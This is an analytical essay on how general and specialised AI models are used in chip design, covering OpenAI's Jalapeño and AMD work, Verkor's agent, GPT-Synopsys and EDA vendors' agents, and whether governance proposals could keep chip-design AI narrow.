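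AI was therefore probably only a minor reason for Jalapeño's nine-month schedule. In early 2025 the best general model solved only about a third of the code-generation problems in NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark, so engineers must still have written or closely supervised most of the design. A team starting a similar chip now would have much stronger models, so Jalapeño's schedule is weak evidence of how fast that team could work.

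The model's changes contributed even less to the chip's performance. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak output, going by each chip's rated power. Savings of 10% to 13% in the cell area of two units can't explain a lead that large. OpenAI attributes the lead mainly to an architecture that moves less data. When OpenAI announced the chip, Tom's Hardware cautioned that it was not yet known how Jalapeño would compare with the newer generations from NVIDIA and AMD.

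General models have a clearer effon the time between getting a chip back from the factory and being able to use it. Each new language model needs kernels, which are short, heavily tuned programs for the chip's main operations. Using Codex and a GPT Astra model, the team got three language models running at high performance within two months, although it had not originally planned to support them. For selected parts of one of these models, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. Jalapeño's designers had made the chip easier to program by giving it a simple, predictable structure.

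### AMD's processors

OpenAI then applied the same approach to AMD's flagship graphics processor (GPU). AMD let OpenAI's models rewrite the SystemVerilog of important blocks that its own engineers had already optimised heavily. According to 凤凰网, the best result was a 14% improvement in power, performance and area (PPA). OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year.

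AMD has put some of the changes into chip designs that it recently sent for manufacture and added others to its production design files for later versions. It also checked the models' changes to important blocks of its next flagship central processor (CPU), where the PPA gains were in single digits.

A 14% gain in PPA does not mean that AMD's next GPU will be 14% faster. PPA combines three quantities, and companies combine them in different ways. One simple score is

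score = performance / (power × area)

If a block keeps the same speed but uses 7% less power and 6% less area, its score rises by about 14%, since 1 / (0.93 × 0.94) ≈ 1.14.

The effect on a whole chip is even smaller. If a block takes up 5% of the silicon, shrinking it by 14% makes the chip 0.7% smaller. Making the block faster may not raise the chip's clock speed, because the slowest path could be in another block. The 14% was also the largest gain, not the average. The title of Ferreira's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (2026) makes the 14% sound like a figure for the whole processor.

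The time saving is hard to check because it is measured against an estimate of how long AMD's usual methods would have taken. Ferreira calls it alleged. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to impress chip companies, since it and Synopsys are planning GPT-Synopsys.

AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence. Krishna and colleagues note that a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a fault in one block could ruin it, so the changes must have satisfied AMD's engineers and passed its normal sign-off. This is also the first of these cases in which the company taking the risk did not make the model. AMD sent the designs to the factory only recently, so it has probably not yet confirmed the gains on finished chips.

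### Whole processors from a specification

Outsiders can't inspect the circuits in a TPU, Jalapeño or an AMD GPU. OpenAI's report also covers experiments on RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor must execute. Anyone can design a RISC-V processor, or core, and many people have published their designs. OpenAI's models improved existing cores and designed one from a specification. OpenAI presents the results as a sign of progress with GPT-6 Astra.

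The start-up Verkor has published a more detailed account of the same kind of task. Its agent, Design Conductor, produced the RISC-V core mentioned earlier from 219 words of requirements. Verkor built the agent on leading general models, which mostly needed only a command line, a file editor and the ability to start more copies of themselves, though Verkor also gave them a private store of chip-design knowledge.

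The requirements specified a simple processor that works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, with a target clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz. The agent also had Spike, a program that exactly simulates a RISC-V processor, as a trusted reference to test against.

The agent wrote a design proposal and had a copy of itself review it by tracing instructions through the stages by hand. Then it wrote each module with its own testbench, joined the modules, and ran test programs on the whole processor, comparing every result with Spike's.

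The comparison helped the agent find an early fault. A jump instruction tells the processor to continue from somewhere else in the program. By the time the processor carries out the jump, it has already fetched the instruction after the jump, which it must discard. The agent's design didn't discard it. In the test, the third result went into register 5 instead of register 2. The agent wrote a short Python script to search the recorded signals, found that the unwanted instruction was still running, and traced this to the logic that should have discarded it.

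Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. It took several versions of the core through layout, some losing one cycle after a branch and others two. Losing only one cycle required extra logic on the slowest path, but measurements showed that the design could tolerate the added delay. The agent also designed a fast multiplier with four balanced stages, and neither this nor the one-cycle branch delay was in the requirements.

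The finished core ran at 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% short of the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its score on CoreMark, a standard processor test, to that of an Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. They stopped the agent after it had used a certain number of tokens, so it might have improved the design further if it had continued.

Krishna and colleagues also describe the agent's mistakes. It sometimes reasoned about Verilog as though the lines ran one after another, as in ordinary software, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. When the core missed its timing target, the agent tried adding stages before it looked for a simpler cause. It eventually used the timing reports to correct such errors, but this took extra tokens. When the requirements left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower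 processor. For these reasons, they think experienced architects will still have to guide the system.

Verkor nevertheless predicts that teams with such agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. The core is weak support for that prediction because it is so small. Without its memories it covers 2,809 square microns, and about 300,000 copies would fit on the largest chip that a factory can print in one exposure, which is roughly the size of Jalapeño. Verkor has also used the agent to fix functional and timing faults in a much larger processor, but the agent did not design that processor from the beginning.

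Another objection is that the models may have seen RISC-V cores in their training data and partly copied them. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call this argument specious in *Design Conductor 2.0*, but their next project is better evidence against it. In March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, a way to compress the data that a language model stores about text it has already processed. Verkor asked its agent for a circuit that does this. Using models released in April 2026, the agent produced a design with 5,129 floating-point units in about 80 hours. Krishna and colleagues know of no earlier TurboQuant hardware that the models could have copied, although public examples exist for many of the parts.

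The agent designed the circuit for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip whose logic engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Fixing a mistake on an FPGA costs little because it needs no new masks. The one Verkor chose consists of four pieces of silicon, and signals travel slowly between them, so the agent planned the architecture to keep crossings to a minimum.

Testing was harder because the circuit rounds numbers differently from the software it imitates. Small disagreements are normal, but any of them could also indicate a fault, so the agent had to trace each one to its cause. Most were harmless, but one came from a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and the agent replaced it. Verkor had few servers for simulation, so it ran the complete test, with data from a small language model, on only 64 tokens of text.

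The same system designed a floating-point adder for another FPGA. This is similar to what OpenAI's models did for Jalapeño, except that the agent started from a request instead of an existing circuit. Verkor asked for 800 megahertz, and the adder reached 896. It is faster than the adder in AMD's library for these chips, with about as many stages and slightly more logic. Part of the speed came from the agent's search through the layout software's settings.

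The agent tested this adder on 918,000 pairs of numbers, including many chosen to be difficult. Those are a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs, so an engineer would probably want a formal proof before manufacturing a chip with such an adder.

The newer system sometimes aims for too high a clock speed, or rewrites the RTL when a small change to a layout script would do. It may also take 20 minutes to answer a simple question, such as how many floating-point units a design has, because it rechecks the whole project. But Krishna and colleagues now find that human review is the main bottleneck, and the only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts. A rewritten multiplier needs far less review because software can compare it with the original, which is probably why changes of this kind were the ones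 Google, OpenAI and AMD were willing to manufacture.

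## Is a general model trained to use chip-design tools still general?

A general model trained to use chip-design tools probably keeps most of its general abilities. OpenAI and Synopsys describe GPT-Synopsys as a specialised model, but they are building it on OpenAI's general models, and the extra training should add skill with Synopsys's software without removing much else. It is specialised mostly in the software it can run and the customers who can use it. The agents that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell are specialised in much the same way, since all three companies have used NVIDIA's general Nemotron models inside them. Cadence has also announced its own fine-tuned models, so at least one large EDA company still expects specialised weights to be worth paying for.

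### What OpenAI and Synopsys agreed

OpenAI and Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement on 30 September 2026. OpenAI will license Synopsys's EDA tools to develop the model, according to the announcement in Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*. OpenAI needs the tools so that a model can learn to use them, while chip companies normally license them to design chips. OpenAI will pay Synopsys a subscription fee for this training, according to 商傳媒's *AI加速晶片開發* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

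Agents already connect general models to EDA tools. The companies now want the model itself to learn to run the tools as an experienced engineer would, interpret their output and improve a design over many rounds. An engineer would set a goal, such as meeting a timing target or finishing verification, and agents would run the tools and change the design until they had a result ready for review.

OpenAI and Synopsys have not described the training method, but reinforcement learning would suit the job. Suppose a model writes four synthesis scripts for the saturating adder. Two of them use an option that doesn't exist, so the program stops. The third runs, but the adder misses its limit of half a nanosecond, and the fourth meets the limit. If a failed script earns 0, a late circuit 0.5 and a circuit on time 1, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The formula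 used for training Verilog models then gives these advantages:

- each failed script: (0 − 0.375) / 0.41 ≈ −0.9
- the late circuit: (0.5 − 0.375) / 0.41 ≈ +0.3
- the circuit on time: (1 − 0.375) / 0.41 ≈ +1.5

Training would make the choices in the last script more likely and the invented options less likely. General models could benefit from such training, since most of GPT-5.5's mistakes with Cadence's layout program were of this sort.

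A model could learn option names from a manual, but it needs results from the real program to learn which settings make a particular circuit smaller or faster, which is why the licence matters. But layout runs on large blocks are slow, so OpenAI may have to train the model mostly on small designs, which could make its judgement worse on large ones.

GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI's machines. Customers will buy the model, the computing and the tool licences as one service, and OpenAI and Synopsys will share the revenue. They also plan to make the model work with harnesses that customers have built.

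The companies promise not to train the model on customer data, so GPT-Synopsys will be able to read a private design while working on it but won't learn it permanently, unlike ChipNeMo, which was trained on NVIDIA's designs. They will also encrypt the data and let customers control how long the service keeps it and who has access. Customers must still send their designs to OpenAI's machines, which some chip companies will refuse to do.

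Engineers will review and approve the results. Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys's chief executive, has said the model's output must also pass checks by the company's conventional tools, which remain necessary because their answers are exact and repeatable.

When the companies announced the agreement, some chip companies were already trying the technology. The announcement includes no release date or test results, so we can't yet tell how much the training helps. The training can't be essential for all chip work, because GPT-4o improved Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits well before the agreement.

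### Weights, tools, data and users

A chip-design system can be specialised through its weights, the tools it may call, the data it can read or the people allowed to use it. A company can change one of these without changing the others, so a buyer learns very little from the word "specialised" alone.

Further training adjusts a model's weights towards one kind of work, but often leaves most of its other abilities intact. ChipNeMo lost very little, whereas one version of Shi and colleagues' small model stopped using tools. OpenAI has good reason to avoid such losses in GPT-Synopsys, because an agent verifying a chip must also read specifications, make plans and write ordinary programs.

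Limits on tools come from outside the model. An agent that has Yosys but no licence for Design Compiler can still synthesise the adder. It may also be able to write the Design Compiler script, and a licence would let it run that script without any further training. A short list of tools doesn't make a model narrow either, since an agent connected only to chip-design software could still draft a contract or explain a disease.

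Access to documents can matter as much as training. Retrieval roughly tripled the larger LLaMA 2's score on questions about NVIDIA's designs without any change to its weights. A company can also withdraw that access at any time, but it can't easily remove facts a model learned in training.

Developers limit who can use a model through accounts and contracts. NVIDIA has kept ChipNeMo for its own staff, but it publishes Nemotron's weights for anyone to download. These decisions affect who benefits from a model and who could misuse it, but not what it can do.

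| System | Weights | Tools | Data | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChipNeMo | LLaMA 2, trained further on chip data, mostly NVIDIA's own | A document search system; engineers run the scripts it writes | NVIDIA's private designs and documents, in training and through search | NVIDIA's staff |
| ACE-RTL | At first a Verilog-trained model with Claude Sonnet 4; later one general model in every role | A simulator | The problem's specification, code and test results | NVIDIA's researchers, in the published tests |
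| GPT-Synopsys | An OpenAI general model, trained further to use Synopsys's tools | Synopsys's commercial tools | The customer's design, which the companies promise not to train on | Paying customers, after early trials with chip companies |
| Plain coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code | General | A command line, a file editor and any program the user has installed | Any files the user lets it read | Anyone with an account |

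The last two rows differ less than they appear to, because an engineer could give a plain coding agent licences for the same Synopsys tools and access to the same design. The agent would then differ from GPT-Synopsys mainly in its weights.

The value of that difference is unclear. General models still get most layout commands wrong when working from memory, so training has plenty to improve. But Li and colleagues made up for much of that weakness with manuals and expert instructions, without changing the model's weights. A useful trial would compare GPT-Synopsys with a plain agent given similar instructions, and judge both on finished layouts.

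### The models inside the vendors' agents

Synopsys sells its agents under the name AgentEngineer. Downing (2026) counts seven of them in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* and reports that Synopsys planned general availability by the end of 2026. The agents run on a platform called Autopilot, which supplies their skills, memory and access controls.

In July, Synopsys (2026) named Nemotron 3 Ultra as the model in its verification workflow. A lead agent reads the specification, the design and any existing tests, and breaks the job into parts. It directs other agents and tools in tasks that range from planning the tests to tracing the causes of failures. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Agentic AI Chip Design with AMD and Microsoft* covers two workflows that Synopsys built with Microsoft for debugging and layout. Synopsys did not name a model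 for either.

Customers can substitute their own models. Autopilot accepts models from Synopsys, its partners and other companies, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* lists commercial and open-source options, in the cloud or on a customer's own machines. GPT-Synopsys will be closely integrated with Autopilot, but customers should still be able to use other models.

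Cadence's ChipStack, the agent NVIDIA bought for verification, began with a similar range of models. It could use Nemotron, which customers can train further, or a GPT model on OpenAI's machines, according to EMSNow's *Cadence Releases ChipStack AI Super Agent*. Cadence put its own expertise into what it calls a Mental Model, which All About Circuits compares to the understanding an engineer builds by reading specifications and manuals and talking to colleagues. The Mental Model lets a general model such as GPT-5 work with Cadence's data, which the company has checked in advance.

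A version of ChipStack announced in June 2026 runs on Nemotron and also works with Codex and Claude Code, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026), so Nemotron is an obvious candidate for the unnamed model behind NVIDIA's own ChipStack agent.

Siemens also uses Nemotron in its Fuse agents and lets customers bring their own models. But Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) argues that generic AI frameworks are unsuitable for EDA because language models lack knowledge of the field, can't handle EDA file formats, don't fit into existing design environments and don't meet chip companies' security needs.

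Only the lack of knowledge is clearly a problem with the model's weights, and Siemens addresses this mainly by giving the model a search system and a store of EDA data. The other problems concern the software around the model. Siemens therefore makes a good case for specialised tools and data, but a much weaker one for a specialised model.

In one of Siemens' demonstrations, the expertise goes into the harness. An engineer asks an agent to characterise a library of cells overnight and to fix any problems without help. Characterisation means working out how fast each cell is and how much power it uses at different temperatures, voltages and qualities of silicon. The results go into a library file like the adder script's `gates.db`. Written skills guide the agent when a run fails, and Siemens' conventional engines check its work at each step. Siemens also used NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's software for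 training agents, to improve those skills and the connections to its tools, both of which are parts of the harness.

Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* describes NVIDIA as supplying a common platform to all three companies. If three competitors can use the same family of general models, their products probably differ because of their engines, data and written expertise rather than the model.

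Specialised training still has some value. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on ACE-RTL's examples, so the vendors started from a general model that was already fairly capable in Verilog. An agent that accepts a different model also may not work equally well with it. Three general models got similar scores in the ACE-RTL loop, but that loop had access to the grading tests. None of the three vendors seems to have published scores comparing several models in one of its own agents.

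### The case for specialised systems

Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and offers a general coding agent called Kiro. Its chip group has used Kiro for work on Trainium and argues that general models need hardware-specific tools and workflows.

The experiments by Patel and colleagues on verification and by Li and colleagues on layout support this, because specialist tools and written instructions made the general models' work cheaper or better. But neither team had to retrain the model. Amazon's position is therefore a reason to build better harnesses, and is compatible with leaving most of the design work to a general model.

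Cadence makes a stronger claim for specialisation with Maestro, a set of models for its chip-design agents that it announced in October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models built to run specialized chip design*, reports that customers can run the models on their own machines and train them further on their own designs, which makes Maestro a commercial version of ChipNeMo's approach. GPT-Synopsys will not offer this, at least at first, because it runs on OpenAI's machines and does not learn from customer data.

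Cadence rated Maestro's results in early design tests as up to 30% better than a general-purpose model's, according to EconoTimes' *Cadence Introduces Maestro Chip-Design AI With On-Premises Option* (2026). The figure deserves some weight because few companies have compared the two kinds of model on real design work. But 30% was the best result, not the average, and Cadence was comparing a product it sells with another company's. Maestro was not due to reach its first customers until the last quarter of 2026, so independent results may not appear for some time.

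Maestro's lead, even if real, doesn't show that chip design needs a model with no general abilities. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so Maestro, like ChipNeMo, depends on earlier training that somebody else may have paid for. Maestro's strongest advantage may be privacy. A company that won't send unreleased RTL to OpenAI could use Maestro in-house, although it could also download and train Nemotron.

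The start-up Cognichip is also building a specialised system. The best argument for doing so is that public hardware code is scarce, so a firm that obtained private designs could teach a model things that public text doesn't contain. But no published test seems to compare Cognichip's system with a leading general model on the same designs, and the record is discouraging, since general models soon overtook NVIDIA's specialised Verilog generator.

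ChipAgents has taken a more mixed approach, adapting NVIDIA's Nemotron models for some of its agents instead of training a model from scratch. The highest score in its test of the full design flow was only 16.6%, from an agent that used a general model. ChipAgents can reasonably cite that low score as a reason to buy specialist help, but the score is no evidence that the help has to come from specialised weights.

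### What is left for the specialist firms

Synopsys is plainly not being replaced yet, because OpenAI is paying it a fee while the model learns its tools and a share of the revenue when customers use the model. Ghazi said the arrangement should add to Synopsys's business rather than take sales from it, 商傳媒 reports. Investors seemed to agree, as the company's shares rose by as much as 7% after the announcement. They may also have been responding to its forecast of 15% revenue growth for the 2027 financial year, which was above the 11.19% analysts had expected.

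Synopsys's position is strong because it owns the engines. If the licence ends, a model that has learned to use Design Compiler keeps the skill but can no longer run the software. Agents also use the software on every attempt, and they can make far more attempts than engineers do. If Synopsys charges for that use, better general models could increase demand for its engines.

Synopsys's AgentEngineer business looks less secure. Part of what it sells is knowledge of how to operate Synopsys's tools, and GPT-Synopsys is an attempt to teach that knowledge to an OpenAI model. The revenue-sharing agreement gives Synopsys some protection. In the longer term, the company also has to worry about general models writing new engines.

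Firms that don't own engines have less to bargain with. They can sell harnesses, private adaptation and collections of expert instructions, but stronger general models have already made some of these, such as VerilogCoder's planner and waveform tool, less necessary.

Such firms can also supply the tasks from which general models learn. Reinforcement learning requires a design problem, tools to work on it and an automatic way to score the result, and a benchmark like the one from ChipAgents has all three. NVIDIA has already reused the training examples from its specialised Verilog model to train its general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

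The specialist firms are therefore mostly becoming suppliers to general models. The product most at risk is a separate chip-design language model with no private data or engine behind it. Maestro could still reverse part of this trend if independent tests confirm its lead, especially among companies that insist on keeping their designs in-house.

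## Can AI for chip design still be kept narrow?

Narrow AI can still handle parts of chip design, but banning general models from the whole process would give up much of what AI has recently added. Narrow optimisers remain good at jobs with a fixed set of moves and a clear score, such as choosing an adder's structure, but they can't read a specification or work out why a simulation failed. Companies would also have strong reasons to break the ban, and inspectors would struggle to detect some breaches.

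### What the proposals mean by narrow

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to forbid AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly everything. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes narrow AI as a system that is trained for one task or a family of tasks and that needs retraining to do anything else. Its examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are highly capable, work across many subjects and act with little supervision, all at once.

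Aguirre would have companies build "Tool AI" instead, a wider category than narrow AI. It can include a general model of roughly human ability, as long as people have guaranteed control over it. He proposes limiting the computing that goes into a model to 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. He estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fiftieth of the limit, and that other models of mid-2024 were within a factor of a few of GPT-4's figure. GPT-4o, which improved the arithmetic circuits in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, came out in 2024, so it was probably well below the limit. Aguirre's main provisions cover AI chips at length, because he wants governments to track and restrict them, but none deals with AI that designs chips.

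In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposes limiting an AI system's task rather than its knowledge. He describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job, that together could do whatever a single general agent could. A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, and Drexler considers that compatible with safety if translating is all it does. In a chapter on design engineering, a category that includes chip design, he argues that the work divides into subtasks that don't need an agent, and that human oversight of them adds value.

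Drexler wrote this before companies routinely adapted one general model to many jobs. The planner, coder and debugger in VerilogCoder look rather like his services, but all three used the same general model. HORIZON later scored higher with a single agent, though it also used a stronger model.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people for at least 20 years. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, explains it in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The plan requires AI to be "bounded", meaning its developer can state before release what it will and won't be able to do. AlphaFold easily meets this requirement because it can only output protein structures. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound a general system too, although nobody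 has done it.

The plan would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. This ban covers only what Miotti calls found systems, which are produced by training rather than written by hand. If GPT-4 had helped considerably to develop GPT-5, that would have broken the rule. When the interviewer asked about NVIDIA's use of AI to design chips, Miotti replied that the plan does not cover it.

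A chip-design process with no general AI is therefore a stricter idea than anything in these three texts. It is still worth testing because it is the plainest meaning of "keep it narrow" and the easiest to write into a rule.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thinks such arrangements would not last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern compares tools, which give advice for people to act on, with agents, which act for themselves.

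Gwern's first argument is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time the improved part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. Verification takes about half the time in a chip project. If tools did everything else instantly, p would be 0.5 and p/s would be zero, so the project would go only twice as fast. The people who check the tools' work and carry it from one tool to the next become the bottleneck. A company can speed up their work only by handing more of it to the AI.

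The second argument is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to spend on a problem and which experiment to run next, whereas a tool can only use what people give it. NVIDIA's ACE-RTL supports this, since it made large gains by testing and revising its work in a loop.

Gwern adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice. Gwern admits that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. Agents do not always learn this. In the March 2026 study of Verilog agents, some models scored lower with tools than without them.

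Gwern's essay is about tools and agents, though, not narrow and general systems. PrefixRL is an agent of a sort, because it learns by acting and measuring the result, but it can only add or remove joins in an adder. Competition could have given chip companies many more narrow agents like it. The pressure towards general models comes mostly from decisions that span several design steps. When a layout misses its timing target, somebody has to decide whether to change a setting, move the blocks or rewrite the RTL. An optimiser built for one of these can't compare it with the other two.

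Customers add to this pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, points out that AI companies build agents because their users want them. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens now all sell agents to chip designers.

The case for keeping chip-design AI narrow depends on three claims: that narrow systems can deliver the gains, that companies will keep using them when general models are available, and that outsiders can tell the two apart.

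### Could narrow systems deliver the gains?

Engineers designed chips before any of these systems existed, so nobody needs general AI to make a chip. The important question is how much of the recent improvement would remain without it.

Much of what AI can do to optimise chip designs would still be possible without general language models. NVIDIA, for example, would still have its specialist tools PrefixRL and NVCell. PrefixRL's 25% saving on a 64-bit adder is larger than any that OpenAI reported for a circuit in Jalapeño, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI started from different circuits.

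These systems succeeded because their builders could write down the permitted moves and the score in advance. Much of a designer's work can't be specified this way. Whether an adder should treat its inputs as signed or unsigned depends on what the customer meant. When every version of ACE-RTL's jitter detector failed, the agent had to identify that they all started checking too early. Verkor's agent had to weigh a lost cycle after each branch against extra delay on the slowest path. Each decision used text written for people, or knowledge from another part of the design.

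Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task and fairly small AI systems can do it with fair reliability, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough to be safe. Chip design resembles driving in this respect, because most of the work is routine and the expensive failures come from the rest.

Training a language model only on chip design is unpromising because there is too little text. NVIDIA collected 23.1 billion tokens for ChipNeMo, about 1% of the two trillion that Meta had used to train LLaMA 2. A model trained only on NVIDIA's text would have had to learn English from bug reports and manuals.

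There is also some evidence that broad training helps a model learn difficult skills. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes results in which complex skills build on simpler ones, so developers probably can't skip broad training if they want the best performance on complex tasks. According to RealKM's *The benefits of narrow AI, and the challenges in its creation* (2025), most domain-specific models are general models with further training. Every specialised Verilog model whose training is described above fits that pattern.

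Aguirre suggests a compromise in which a developer uses half of its computing for general training and half for training on a narrower range of tasks. Nobody in chip design has come close to that split. NVIDIA's extra training of ChipNeMo-13B used 1.3% as much computing as Meta's original training. A model trained with Aguirre's split might be much better at chip design than ChipNeMo was, but it would still begin as a general model.

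AI for chip design can therefore be kept narrow for adders, cells and block placement, but not for specifications, debugging and most RTL. Verification takes half of the project time, so a company limited to narrow systems would lose help with the work that takes its engineers the most time.

### Would companies stay with them?

NVIDIA, Synopsys and Cadence have not kept to narrow AI so far. NVIDIA has some of the best narrow optimisers in the industry, but it has also given tens of thousands of employees access to general coding agents. Synopsys and Cadence sell narrow optimisers and now also build agents on general models. None of the three has had to choose between the two, because a general model can call a narrow optimiser as a tool.

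AMD's experience gives a rough idea of how much time a company could lose by not using general models. OpenAI says that its models' work on AMD's graphics processor took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. If two companies started the same work on the same day, and one took five months with general models while the other took twelve without them, the second would fall seven months behind on that step.

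That illustration assumes a lot. The figure of twelve months is only OpenAI's estimate. The slower company might also narrow the gap with better optimisers or more engineers. And the whole chip is seven months late only if everything else is waiting for this step. If the rest of the design takes ten months in either case, then

delay to the chip = (the longer of 12 and 10) − (the longer of 5 and 10) = 12 − 10 = 2 months

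The delay also doesn't necessarily grow with each generation. Three generations would put the company 21 months behind only if each one had to wait for the previous one and the same step delayed the chip every time.

Even two months could matter to a company that competes to sell each new AI processor first. Chip companies accept slow steps such as sign-off because skipping them would hurt their own business. They have less reason to accept delays from a rule that protects the public from general AI, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

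Aguirre would use liability to change that calculation. The developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer was not at fault. A developer could escape this standard by proving to an approved auditor that its system was narrow, weak, passive or reliably controllable. The rule might affect OpenAI, which would be liable for everything its models did. It would give AMD less reason to change, because an AI that rewrites a multiplier is unlikely to injure anyone, and AMD checks the multiplier anyway.

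If a rule bound every company, none would be at a disadvantage for obeying it. But a company that secretly broke the rule would gain the whole advantage, and so would companies in countries that had not adopted it. Such a rule could last only if inspectors could catch violations.

### Could an outsider tell the difference?

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected a messy series of small improvements to blur the line between narrow and general AI. In chip design, some tools are still clearly narrow. PrefixRL takes a diagram of an adder and outputs a change to it, and an inspector could confirm in an afternoon that it has no way to accept an English sentence.

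Models like ChipNeMo are harder to classify. ChipNeMo has a specialised job, but tests on other subjects would show that it is almost as general as LLaMA 2. An inspector therefore has to decide whether to examine the model's job or its abilities, and either kind of evidence is incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished circuit | Structures that people seldom draw | Which person or program proposed them |
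| A system's inputs and outputs | Whether it can handle anything but circuits | A general model that wrote the system |
| Scores on unrelated tests | How much general ability remains | Abilities that the developer has suppressed or hidden |
| Training records | The base model, and any models that wrote the training data | Training that the company left out of the records |
| Logs of tools and accounts | Which models the engineers used | Work on machines outside the logs |

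The finished circuit is the weakest evidence of what kind of system designed it. When a model shortens a twelve-wire sum to nine wires, the result is identical to what a careful engineer would write. An odd-looking adder might suggest that a machine designed it, but not that the machine was a general model, because PrefixRL, a narrow system, also produced odd adders.

Training records are more useful, especially under Aguirre's rules for counting. A fine-tuned model's total includes the training of the model it started from, so ChipNeMo-13B would count as about 373,600 GPU hours rather than the 4,940 that NVIDIA added. If a larger model supplied the training examples, its computing counts too. The Verilog model in ACE-RTL took around 10,000 GPU hours to train, but its total would also include the training of the Qwen model it started from and of the two general models that wrote its examples.

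A company could still use a general model to write a narrow program. An engineer might ask a coding agent to write a program that searches for small adders, then keep the program and cancel the account. An inspector would later find an ordinary narrow optimiser. This method is realistic, since coding agents already improve OpenROAD and NVIDIA's agents have written layout-rule checks. Aguirre's count follows a program's history back through any AI output that fed into it, but stops where a person has made a significant change, so an engineer who revised the program heavily might reset the count to zero.

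Inspectors would also need to see logs that show unreleased designs, which chip companies rarely share with anyone. Some won't send them even to a supplier under contract. Aguirre's approach eases this a little by making the developer prove that a system is narrow, so the inspector doesn't have to prove that it isn't. The maker of PrefixRL could do that in a page, but OpenAI could not do it for GPT-Synopsys, because the underlying model was trained for far more than chip design. OpenAI would have to argue instead that people could reliably control it.

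### Making a general model narrower

If the useful systems all begin as general models, developers might still cut them down before anyone uses them. One method is distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher. For each token, training reduces

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to `sum[8]`, 6% to `sum[7]` and 4% to everything else, while the student gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is about 0.76, and it would fall to 0.39 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns which wrong answers are nearly right as well as which answer is best. A simpler version trains the student on text that the teacher has written, which is how NVIDIA made most of the examples for ACE-RTL's Verilog model.

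That model briefly led the general models on NVIDIA's own test, so distillation can produce a small model that writes Verilog well. But to keep up, a developer needs a better teacher each time, so somebody has to keep training general models, even if distillation could reduce the number of companies that run one. The student is also often less narrow than it looks. NVIDIA's, for example, started from a general coding model.

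Another method is to remove abilities that the job doesn't need. IAIFI describes one way to do this after broad training, using a penalty called group lasso. The developer sorts the model's parameters into groups and trains it on the chosen task to reduce

error on the task + λ × (the sum of the sizes of all the groups)

The size of a group is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters, so a group containing 0.3 and 0.4 has size 0.5. Setting both to zero would reduce the penalty by 0.5λ, which lowers the total loss if the error rises by less than that. Training therefore zeroes the groups that matter little to the task, and the developer deletes them. The resulting model should be smaller and cheaper to run, and might have fewer dangerous abilities.

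Narrowing a model for chip design is difficult because the work uses so many abilities. An agent that verifies a processor reads English, plans, does arithmetic and writes Python, so a model that kept all of these abilities would still be fairly general. The abilities also seem to overlap inside the model. When Farazi and colleagues adjusted a small model to improve its Verilog, its Python also improved, so removing a model's ability to write Python might damage its Verilog.

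Removing a subject from a model is more practical than removing a skill. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes keeping a system capable enough where its users want help and incapable elsewhere. Miotti gives the example of a developer who can guarantee that a model has seen no chemistry in training and has not worked any out from other material. A chip-design model could probably do without most of biology and much of chemistry, and removing them would make it less useful to someone trying to build a biological weapon. But it would still need programming, which an AI would also need to help build a stronger AI or break into a computer.

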